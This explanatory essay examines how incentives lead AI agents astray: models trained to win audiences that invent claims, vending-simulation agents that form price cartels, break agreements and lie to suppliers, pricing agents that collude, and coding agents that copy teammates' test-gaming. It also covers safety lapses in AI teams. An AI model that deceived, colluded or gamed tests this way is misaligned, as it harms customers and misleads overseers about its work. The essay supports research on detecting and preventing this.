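$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{10}\big[(a_{\text{Ana}} + s_{\text{Ana}}) - (a_{\text{Ben}} + s_{\text{Ben}})\big].$$

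One more ticket for Ana raises her chance of winning the bonus by ten percentage points, and so does one fewer for Ben. If the bonus is 10 dollars, either change is worth a dollar to her, but the manager gains a ticket in the first case and loses one in the second.

Ana can sabotage Ben quietly by leaving him the worst printers, answering his questions slowly, or keeping her fixes out of the manual. Under the shared bonus she received half the value of each write-up, but in a tournament every ticket that her write-up helps Ben close counts against her.

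How much damage this does depends on how easy sabotage is. Suppose a ticket is worth a dollar to the manager, closing $a$ extra tickets costs an agent $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$ dollars of effort, and blocking $s$ of the other agent's tickets costs $\tfrac{1}{2}ks^2$. A bonus of $10x$ dollars leads each agent to choose $a = x$ and $s = x/k$, so the surplus per agent is

$$x - \frac{x}{k} - \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{x^2}{2k},$$

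which is largest at $x = (k-1)/(k+1)$. If sabotage is impossible, the best bonus is 10 dollars and the surplus is 50 cents per agent. At $k = 4$ the best bonus falls to 6 dollars and the surplus to 22.5 cents. If sabotage is as cheap as work ($k = 1$), it undoes every extra ticket, and the manager does best to offer no bonus. Lazear argued in 1989 that firms should narrow the gaps in pay where colleagues can hurt one another's work.

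Rivals can also agree to stop competing. The bonus stays the same however many tickets they close, so Ana and Ben could both work less and split it.

### Training models to win an audience

In a market, a seller can win a sale by seeming better than a rival. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this incentive affects language models. For each of 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon, a model wrote two sales pitches, and twenty simulated customers each read both and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played each customer based on a short biography, and some of the biographies described film characters.

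El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. The first, rejection fine-tuning, kept the pitch that most customers preferred and trained the model to write more like it. The second, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements based on congressional candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained and untrained versions then competed on new material, and GPT-4o checked their output for several kinds of harm.

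In their abstract, El and Zou report these results:

- a 6.3 percent increase in sales, with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing
- a 4.9 percent gain in vote share, with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric
- a 7.5 percent increase in engagement, with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behaviour

The social media figures all come from one model trained with one method, but the sales figures come from Llama under two training methods, and the election figures combine a vote share result from Llama with rhetoric results from Qwen. The gains and harms are also measured differently. A 6.3 percent increase in sales means that customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, while the harms are relative increases, often from a low base. The table below pairs each gain with the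 harm from the same model, trained with text feedback.

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained version | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
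| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But Llama's disinformation fell, even though it also won more likes.

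"Disinformation" here means any figure missing from the source text. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Another wrote a sales pitch that described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

### Why would competition produce lies?

Both pitches in a contest described the same product, so a model could win only by making it sound better, for example by inventing a feature. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it or leave a bad review, and the seller faced no penalty for the invention. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could check claims and punish false ones. Real sellers do face such penalties, but some lies are hard for buyers to detect, and a rival who loses sales to them may start lying too.

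The prompts included an instruction to stay true to the product description, the biography or the article. But the training rewarded only winning, so a model lost no reward by ignoring that instruction.

It is less clear that the models had to lie to sell more. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, but its share of sales rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the increase in misrepresentation may therefore be a side effect of training a model on its own writing. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have helped test this, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones.

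One set of pitches was also tested on real people. Across 925 choices, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had, so the simulation predicted people's overall preference. The test didn't measure whether false claims caused that preference, or whether buyers would have been satisfied with their purchase.

The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose. Disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

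### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, gives agents ways to beat a rival besides a sales pitch. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo test, in which one agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. The aim is to finish with as much money as possible.

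According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, persuading all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40 percent discount.

Later models differed in how they competed. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a comment by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that the company's GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman is not neutral, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next Opus model still joined price cartels, but less often, and the company found none of the deception it had seen in earlier versions. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5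 as a step back towards the earlier models. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable started price collusion.

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5 compete against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol cut its price to $2.14 once the others had agreed.

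Suppose customers buy 90 drinks a day and always use the cheapest machine. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 30 drinks and makes $19.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, while the other two make nothing, so Sol has an incentive to break the agreement. The agreement is a social dilemma for the machines' operators. Sol's broken promise was dishonest, but customers are better off when the agreement fails because drinks are cheaper.

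TechFeed reports that Andon Labs counted 11 violations of agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business unprompted and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It told suppliers about better offers that did not exist. Opus 4.6 had promised customers refunds and not paid them. Opus 5 didn't promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that called for them.

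All this apparently gave Opus 5 no advantage over Sol, which finished the Arena contest with about $7,400. Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Opus 5's better-known figure of $11,182 is its average balance in the solo test, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) present it as a result of the competition.

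It is therefore uncertain whether misconduct is profitable in the Arena. GPT-5.5 won without it and Opus 5 narrowly lost with a lot of it, but Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The opponents also changed between contests, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's conduct was due to its opponents.

### Did the agents only do what they were told?

If a designer asks only for profit and gets a cartel, the choice of proxy is at least partly to blame. This gives some support to the objection that the agents were told to make money and did so. In a game scored in dollars, a price agreement is a good move, and it hurts nobody outside the game.

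However, models with the same aim behaved quite differently, so the instruction can't fully explain their behaviour. When employers tell a manager to maximise profit, few mean that the manager should lie to suppliers. Andon Labs suspects that training rewards such behaviour and that the models then justify it in their own reasoning.

People who say that a simulation does no harm assume that the agents would behave better in a real business. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business. Anthropic's safety tests had found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models, which suggests that good behaviour in a standard audit may not carry over to a contest for money.

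The objection does suggest the simple remedy of telling the agents not to collude. Researchers have tried this in simpler markets, where they can calculate what prices should be.

### High prices without an agreement

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) use the same basic market. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round, each firm's AI agent sets a price, and a formula determines how many customers buy from each firm. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The agents can't communicate, but they can see each other's past prices.

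| | Price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Nash equilibrium) | $1.47 | 47.1 | 22.3 |
| Both firms act as one monopoly | $1.93 | 36.5 | 33.8 |

Moving from the first row to the second raises profit by half, while customers pay 31 percent more and buy 23 percent less. Profit can therefore be a good measure of how well an agent runs a firm but a bad measure of how well the market works.

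Agents can keep prices high without exchanging emails. Suppose two agents charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price to about $1.66, the most profitable reply. Its profit rises from 33.8 to 41.2 for that round. If the other agent responds by charging the competitive price from then on, both will earn 22.3 per round. The price cut gains 7.4 once and loses 11.5 in every later round, so an agent that expects retaliation won't cut its price.

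Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found evidence that GPT-4 agents reason in this way, in experiments that Garra summarises. They reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with worries about starting a price war, and ran it again. The agent then set a higher price. Small changes to the instructions also affected prices. Garra repeated part of the work with DeepSeek-V3.1, using two prompts that didn't mention collusion. The average price was $1.73 with a warning against undermining profitability and $1.40 with a note that lower prices usually sell more.

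### Bans, warnings and fines

The two Bertrand studies tested several remedies. The competitive price is about $1.47 in every row of this table.

| Remedy | Model | Price without it | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written ban on collusion | DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | $1.67 | $1.90 |
| Written ban on collusion | GPT-5.4 | $1.55 | $1.47 |
| Fines from a warden model, two firms | DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | $1.67 | $1.64 |
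| Fines from a warden model, three firms | DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | $1.55 | $1.63 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | DeepSeek-V3.1 | $1.73 | $1.58 |
| Damages that grow with the overcharge | DeepSeek-V3.1 | $1.73 | $1.51 |

With the small DeepSeek model, the written ban left customers paying more and firms earning less, probably because the model had become confused about how to set prices. GPT-5.4 went straight to the competitive price. That may have been easier than it sounds, since the experimenters began each game with sample prices within five cents of the competitive one, so a cautious agent could comply by leaving its price roughly where it was.

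The warden was a copy of the same language model, assigned to fine the firms to keep prices low. Its fines had little effect with two firms. With three, profits rose from 15 percent to 31 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, although the margins of error overlap. The warden's instructions were to fine as little as possible and have minimal impact on profitability, which may partly explain these results. It took 4.2 percent of profit from the two firms and 2.8 percent from the three.

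Garra's damages worked much better, bringing prices close to the competitive level. Each firm's reported profit was

$$\tilde{\pi} = \pi - \phi X,$$

where $\pi$ is its profit before damages, $X$ is the overcharge it has built up over time, and $\phi$ is the chance of detection, which rises as market prices move above the competitive level. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only that high prices brought in less money than before.

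The difference comes from how much the penalty changes with the price, not from the penalty's size. Under the prompt that stressed profitability, Garra's firms paid an average of 4.7 percent of their profit late in the game, about as much as the warden took from its two firms. In the market above, moving to the monopoly price gains each firm 11.5. A fine of 1 at both prices leaves that gain intact, but a penalty of 12 at the monopoly price and nothing at the competitive price removes it, and firms that respond to the penalty will rarely pay it. Garra's idea comes from the economist Joseph Harrington, whose 2005 model of cartels predicts that fixed fines don't affect the long-run price but damages do.

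The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Garra also ran each condition just seven times per prompt and chose the penalty's settings by hand.

Garra got the largest price cut without any penalty, by adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. When the prompt stressed profitability, the agents' average price fell to $1.33, below even the new competitive price of $1.38. To use this method, a regulator would have to find or run a real business.

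### What would a regulator measure?

To calculate an overcharge, a regulator needs to know the competitive price. Garra could work it out because the simulation's demand formula was known. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* acknowledges that this isn't possible in real markets, where nobody knows the true demand.

A regulator who instead read the agents' reasoning for signs of collusion might miss it, the same study suggests. The researchers altered the small DeepSeek model's internal activity as it reasoned, and its average price ranged from $1.49 to $1.77 depending on the strength and direction of the change. A model that read the written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout, and six other models also failed to track the change. The alteration was artificial, though, and the reasoning was sometimes informative.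 When the researchers explicitly told agents to collude, the reading model's suspicion score rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10.

The paper concludes that firms should have to certify an agent's behaviour in test markets before letting it set real prices. Certification avoids the need to prove intent, but the test markets would have to resemble the ones in which the agent will work.

### Penalties based on market shares

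*Institutional AI* tests sanctions in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms each made two products, and each firm had lower costs for one of them. They could collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product mostly to the other.

The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. Without any rules, 50 percent of runs ended in severe collusion. A written prohibition in the prompt reduced this only to 44.4 percent, an average across models that responded differently. The prohibition seemed to make Grok-4 Fast less collusive but made GPT-5 Mini more so.

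In the third condition, software enforced published rules. It issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, then a suspension from the market. These penalties were meant to satisfy Becker's condition and were much heavier than the warden's. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs. The software imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and firms in 81 of the 90 runs received at least one sanction, so publishing the rules was seldom enough to make firms comply from the start.

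But the study defines collusion by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 when two firms split the market evenly and 1 when one firm has all of it. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. The software used the same two quantities to decide when to impose penalties, so the firms were evaluated partly on measures they had an incentive to lower.

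Neither measure is the price customers pay. The study copies an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which the price of a product was 100 minus half the total quantity. One firm paid 40 to make each unit and the other paid 50. With those figures, and assuming the second product mirrors the first, the study's definitions give the following grades.

| Outcome for one product | Low-cost firm makes | High-cost firm makes | Price | Grade |
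|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | No collusion |
| Low-cost firm has a monopoly | 60 | 0 | 70 | Severe |
| A division Lin and colleagues often saw | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | Severe |
| Both firms cut output by 18 percent | 38.2 | 21.8 | 70 | No collusion |

In the third row, the firms have divided the market but produce so much that customers pay less than they would under competition, yet the grade is still severe. The drop from 50 to 5.6 percent is therefore good evidence that penalties stopped firms from dividing the market, but weak evidence that customers paid less. Total profit fell by 16 percent, but the fines account for part of that.

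The last row is the more serious problem for a regulator. Both firms earn more than under competition and customers pay the monopoly price, but market shares and specialisation haven't changed. The software also checked for firms changing output at the same time, so it might detect them while they were cutting output. Afterwards, they could keep the price at 70 without raising the market-share or specialisation measures. *Institutional AI* warns that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, but these firms wouldn't even need to keep their measures just below a threshold.

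## How does one agent's gaming spread to the others?

Ana has been earning easy money by closing the tickets of customers who have stopped replying. Ben has never tried this, but he can see in the support desk's shared log how Ana closed each ticket and that the manager paid her for it. The log gives him a method that works and a reason to think the manager allows it. He may copy Ana even though nobody pays him to match her, unlike the validators on Bittensor, who copied one another's scores because they were paid for matching.

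AI agents that work in teams often share a log of this kind. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real attack in 2026 in which agents used methods that other agents had posted on a message board.

### A test that correct code fails

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of copying, with 20,111 AI agents. The design and analysis of each experiment were fixed in advance. Each agent had to write a short program and could run a set of tests on it. Passing the tests was the proxy for the goal of writing a correct program.

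Code that passes its tests is usually correct, so Vaid used problems from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark that separates the two by making one test in each problem expect a wrong answer. For example, a test may require a program that checks for prime numbers to classify 7 as not prime. Correct code fails that test, so an agent that passes every test has gamed the proxy.

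The instructions prohibited agents from tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish the task honestly could stop and explain why. Vaid calls it cheating when an agent breaks these rules to pass the faulty test.

### From 7 percent to 94

Of the agents working alone, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put 408 agents into teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each team had a record of the code its members had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The record was empty in the first round, yet 33 percent of the agents cheated.

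The cause was a sentence in the team instructions rather than teamwork itself. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and the solo instructions didn't include it. When Vaid added it to the solo instructions, 30 of 68 agents cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. Telling agents how the proxy worked was enough to make many of them game it, even though their instructions forbade it.

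Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of agents whose record contained only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because whole teams may have been inclined to cheat on some problems from the start. Vaid therefore also planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent for Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

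Most agents in a group can therefore game a proxy that single agents rarely game. If 16 agents each cheated independently at the solo rate of 7 percent, there would be a 69 percent chance that at least one cheated. Once the record shows that the cheat was accepted, most of the others are likely to copy it. A designer who had tested only single agents would expect about one cheat per team.

### Permission or method?

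An accepted cheat might spread because agents infer from the "accepted" label that breaking the rule is allowed in practice. It might also spread because they learn from the code how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Several of Vaid's experiments with Luna help to separate these two explanations.

| What the agents had besides the task | Cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat to copy, no sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
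| The sentence about acceptance only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no labels and no sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted, and the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

These rows come from three experiments, and the agents in the second row worked alone, so the exact differences between rows shouldn't carry much weight. But cheating rose a great deal both when agents had permission without a method and when they had a method without stated permission, so neither explanation is enough by itself.

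Vaid emphasizes permission more than method, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The table supports method at least as strongly. However, a cheat without a label may also suggest permission, since a teammate evidently thought it was worth submitting. Vaid looked for a sign of permission in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is permitted). The model's activity scored 0.49 with an accepted cheat and 0.35 with the same cheat without labels, although the margins of error overlap.

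Withdrawing permission only partly reduced copying. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. An agent that reads a rejected cheat can still learn a working method from it. Vaid didn't test deleting rejected cheats from the record, which would also remove the method.

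Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, came closer to testing whether agents cheat more when a peer makes cheating seem acceptable but doesn't show them how. The three agents in each team had different problems, so they couldn't copy a solution. A scripted fourth agent told them in a chat that it had cheated and that everyone does. Across seven models, this raised the cheating rate only from 62.9 percent to 66.2 percent, while a message from an honest teammate lowered it to 55.7 percent. Four of the models either never cheated or almost always did, whichever message they received. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate, however, rose from 78 percent to 98 percent with the cheating teammate's message and fell from 78 percent to 45 percent with the honest one's. Some agents repeated the cheating teammate's excuse, and one called cheating "the team norm".

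The small average effect is only weak evidence against permission as an explanation. Ozer and colleagues had told every agent that the task is accepted when all tests pass, which is much like the sentence that made Vaid's agents cheat, so many agents may have felt they had permission before anyone spoke. In much smaller tests in Zhang's *The Troy Moment* (2026), no agent broke the rule after learning that a peer had gone unpunished for breaking it, but a forged permission occasionally led agents to do so.

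### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

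The planted cheater can't have started most of this cheating. Its six neighbours made up at most 3 percent of the 191 agents that Vaid hadn't planted, so most of the first 11 percent cheated without having seen a cheat. In another experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. This suggests that a proxy that fails honest work can push agents towards gaming before there is anything to copy.

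The spread also depended on the problem. Vaid gave the networks two problems, and on the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater. If the figures of 44 and 2 percent combine both problems, part of the gap between them comes from which problem the agents had.

Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions. Some agents saw an accepted cheat, then got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. They cheated on the new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if the first agent's record had been empty.

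### Warnings work better before acceptance

An honest agent can slow the spread by posting a team-chat warning that names the faulty test and the rule. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, such a warning cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a separate test with six teammates in the record, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

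The warning lost most of its effect when the record labelled the cheat accepted, with 82 percent of agents cheating, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label. A note in the record from an honest agent that had stopped work on the problem had even less effect, and 78 of 84 agents still copied an accepted cheat. At the support desk, Ben may likewise give little weight to a colleague's objection to Ana's method if he sees that the manager keeps paying her for it.

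### Which models copy?

Vaid ran the first 14 experiments only on Luna, so most of these figures describe one model. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The two Claude models that Ozer and colleagues tested never cheated either.

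Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models to pass coding tests until the models learned to game the tests, then gave code from these models to other models as examples. Given ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 gamed the tests in 85 percent of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent.

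The two studies didn't test any of the same models for copying, so their results could both be right. Their tasks also differed, since Hu and colleagues took the examples from other problems and an agent had to adapt the method to its own. A low rate also depended on the agent having only one attempt. When GPT-5.5 failed and could try again after reading the error messages, it gamed the tests in 14.5 percent of those cases after three examples and 24.9 percent after ten. A model's record in one setting is weak evidence about how it will behave in another.

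### When does gaming die out?

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a small amount of gaming grows. Suppose each agent sees $k$ programs that passed the tests, and a small fraction $x$ of such programs are gamed. The chance that an agent sees a gamed one is about $kx$. If an agent that sees one gamed program games the tests itself with probability $\theta$, new gamed programs appear at a rate of about $kx\theta$ per attempt. Honest programs pass at a rate of about $u$ per attempt. The gamed fraction among the next set of passing programs is therefore about

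$$x' \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x,$$

so gaming grows when $k\theta > u$ and dies out when $k\theta < u$.

With five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying, $k\theta$ is 0.5. If honest attempts pass 80 percent of the time, the gamed fraction shrinks by more than a third at each step. If they pass 25 percent of the time, it doubles at each step. Gaming therefore spreads more easily on hard tasks, because fewer honest attempts pass.

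Hu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They passed code along a chain of agents. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the gamed ones, but on hard tasks, gaming persisted in several models after the original source had left. It grew in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, as comments defending the gamed code became more common and more persuasive.

Vaid's faulty tests are the extreme case because correct code never passes them, so the record contains no accepted honest work. Vaid's highest rates of gaming therefore apply to a team with a broken proxy, and teams whose tests are mostly sound should game less.

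A good record on the proxy can also bring a gaming agent more work. Hu and colleagues had a model assign each task to one of four coders, based partly on their past test results. Several models chose the gaming coder more often than they chose an untrained version of it. Most models that reviewed code also approved more gamed programs when they could see that the programs had passed the tests. In both cases, passing results misled an agent that wasn't gaming.

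### When no agent checks the whole

A bad result can also get through a team if no agent stops it, even when none copies it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of AI agents met business goals better than a single agent but followed ethical guidelines less closely. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to look for the reason.

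In the main task, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coders. The program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team was told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so meeting the first target meant catching at least 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which target to miss. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent's program caught. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

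Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. To measure it, they had a Claude model read every agent's transcript and record, with supporting quotations, whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded whether agents had left the problem to someone else or explained it away.

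Across the five models, single agents caught a share of cases 24 points higher than teams did. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points, so diffusion of responsibility could account for 84 percent of it. But the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them at random, so the behaviours may not have caused that much of the gap. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of a 12-point gap, and even that could have been chance.

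| Change to the team | Gain in safety score, sepsis (points) | Gain in safety score, news (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The specification hardly affected how often agents tested the program or noticed problems, so it probably helped by making each coder more cautious. The combination was the most reliable change on both tasks, though on the news task the teams still did worse than single agents on average.

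Reviews by separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to check the safety of the whole program. On the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. Naming one safety lead closed it for three of the five models.

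## Can a diverging incentive be found and repaired before it does harm?

The support manager could look for a good rate per ticket by paying one rate for a few months, checking how many customers' problems stayed solved, and then trying another. But a bad rate would do harm while it was being tested. Researchers have therefore written programs that run such experiments on simulated agents, or on AI agents still in training, and adjust the rewards according to how well the agents serve the designer's goal.

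### A search with two levels

Let $r$ stand for the incentive scheme, with all its rewards and penalties. Let $\theta^*(r)$ be the behaviour the agents settle into when each pursues its own reward $U_i$ under that scheme, and let $W$ be the designer's score for the goal. The designer's problem is

$$\max_r\; W(\theta^*(r)), \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_i^*(r) \in \arg\max_{\theta_i}\, U_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}^*(r); r)\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

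The agents adapt to the scheme at the inner level, while a search at the outer level changes the scheme and keeps changes that raise $W$. The agents never receive $W$ as a reward.

To see one update, take the measure that credited Ana with 3 for each unit of answering and took away 2 for each unit of prevention. The surplus at a rate of pay $b$ was $b - 6.5b^2$, but suppose the manager doesn't know this formula. The manager tries rates of 0.10 and 0.15, waiting each time for Ana's habits to settle, and finds surpluses of 0.035 and 0.004. The slope is about −0.6, so the manager lowers the rate from 0.10 by a small step, 0.04 times the size of the slope. The new rate is about 0.075, close to the best rate of 1/13, or about 0.077.

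The search would go wrong if the manager scored it on the measure that determines Ana's pay. That measure rises from 1.3 to 1.95 between the two rates, so the manager would keep raising the rate. The search would also go wrong if the manager measured the surplus before Ana had adjusted to the new rate. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes this second problem in simulations. If the scheme and the agents change at similar speeds, the search fits the scheme to behaviour the agents have already abandoned. One remedy is to let the agents adapt quickly and change the scheme slowly.

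### Paying for cooperation

In an early version of this idea, *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planning agent to small games where the players would probably have learned to defect. The planner gave the players extra rewards and punishments, choosing each one by predicting how it would change what they learned next. The players learned to cooperate, and in some games they kept cooperating after the planner was switched off. In others the planner had to keep intervening, although the rewards and punishments it needed shrank over time.

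One repair at the support desk is worthless unless Ana writes the instructions and Ben tests them. A temporary bonus can get them both started, and afterwards neither gains by stopping. But the manual is a social dilemma, so the write-ups will stop when the bonus ends.

Agents can also learn to reward one another. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each agent learns a rule that turns the other agents' actions into rewards for them. It adjusts the rule by estimating how the rewards will change the others' behaviour, and how that will affect its own reward from the task. Each write-up by Ben is worth 2 to Ana but leaves Ben 1 worse off. If she gives him 1.5 of her own reward for it, both gain 0.5. But Ana chooses what to reward for her own benefit, so she might equally reward Ben for leaving her the easy tickets.

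A contract makes such payments binding. Ana and Ben could agree that whoever skips a write-up owes the other 1.5. If Ben writes, Ana then gets 1 by writing and 0.5 by skipping. If Ben skips, she gets 0.5 by writing and 0 by skipping. Writing is now better for Ana whatever Ben does, and the manager hasn't had to search for the right bonus. Contracts produced the most cooperation in *CoopEval*, but they don't repair a bad measure. An empty entry would still satisfy Ana and Ben's contract.

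### Simulated taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) applied the two-level search to income tax. Four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins. Some agents earned much more per house than others. A planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the agents. Each agent maximised the value of its money minus a penalty for its labour. The planner maximised either equality multiplied by productivity or a measure of welfare that gave more weight to agents with low incomes.

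Training both levels at once is unstable, because every change in taxes alters what the agents should do. Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs and then taxes gradually, so that early losses would not teach the agents to avoid working. They also began with highly random tax rates, so the agents learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began searching for a good one.

The first test used an economy so simple that a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax, and the planner found nearly the same rates. In the building economy with four agents, the planner's taxes improved welfare by 8 percent over Saez's formula and the product of equality and productivity by 12 percent. With ten agents, the gains were 2 percent and 8.6 percent, respectively.

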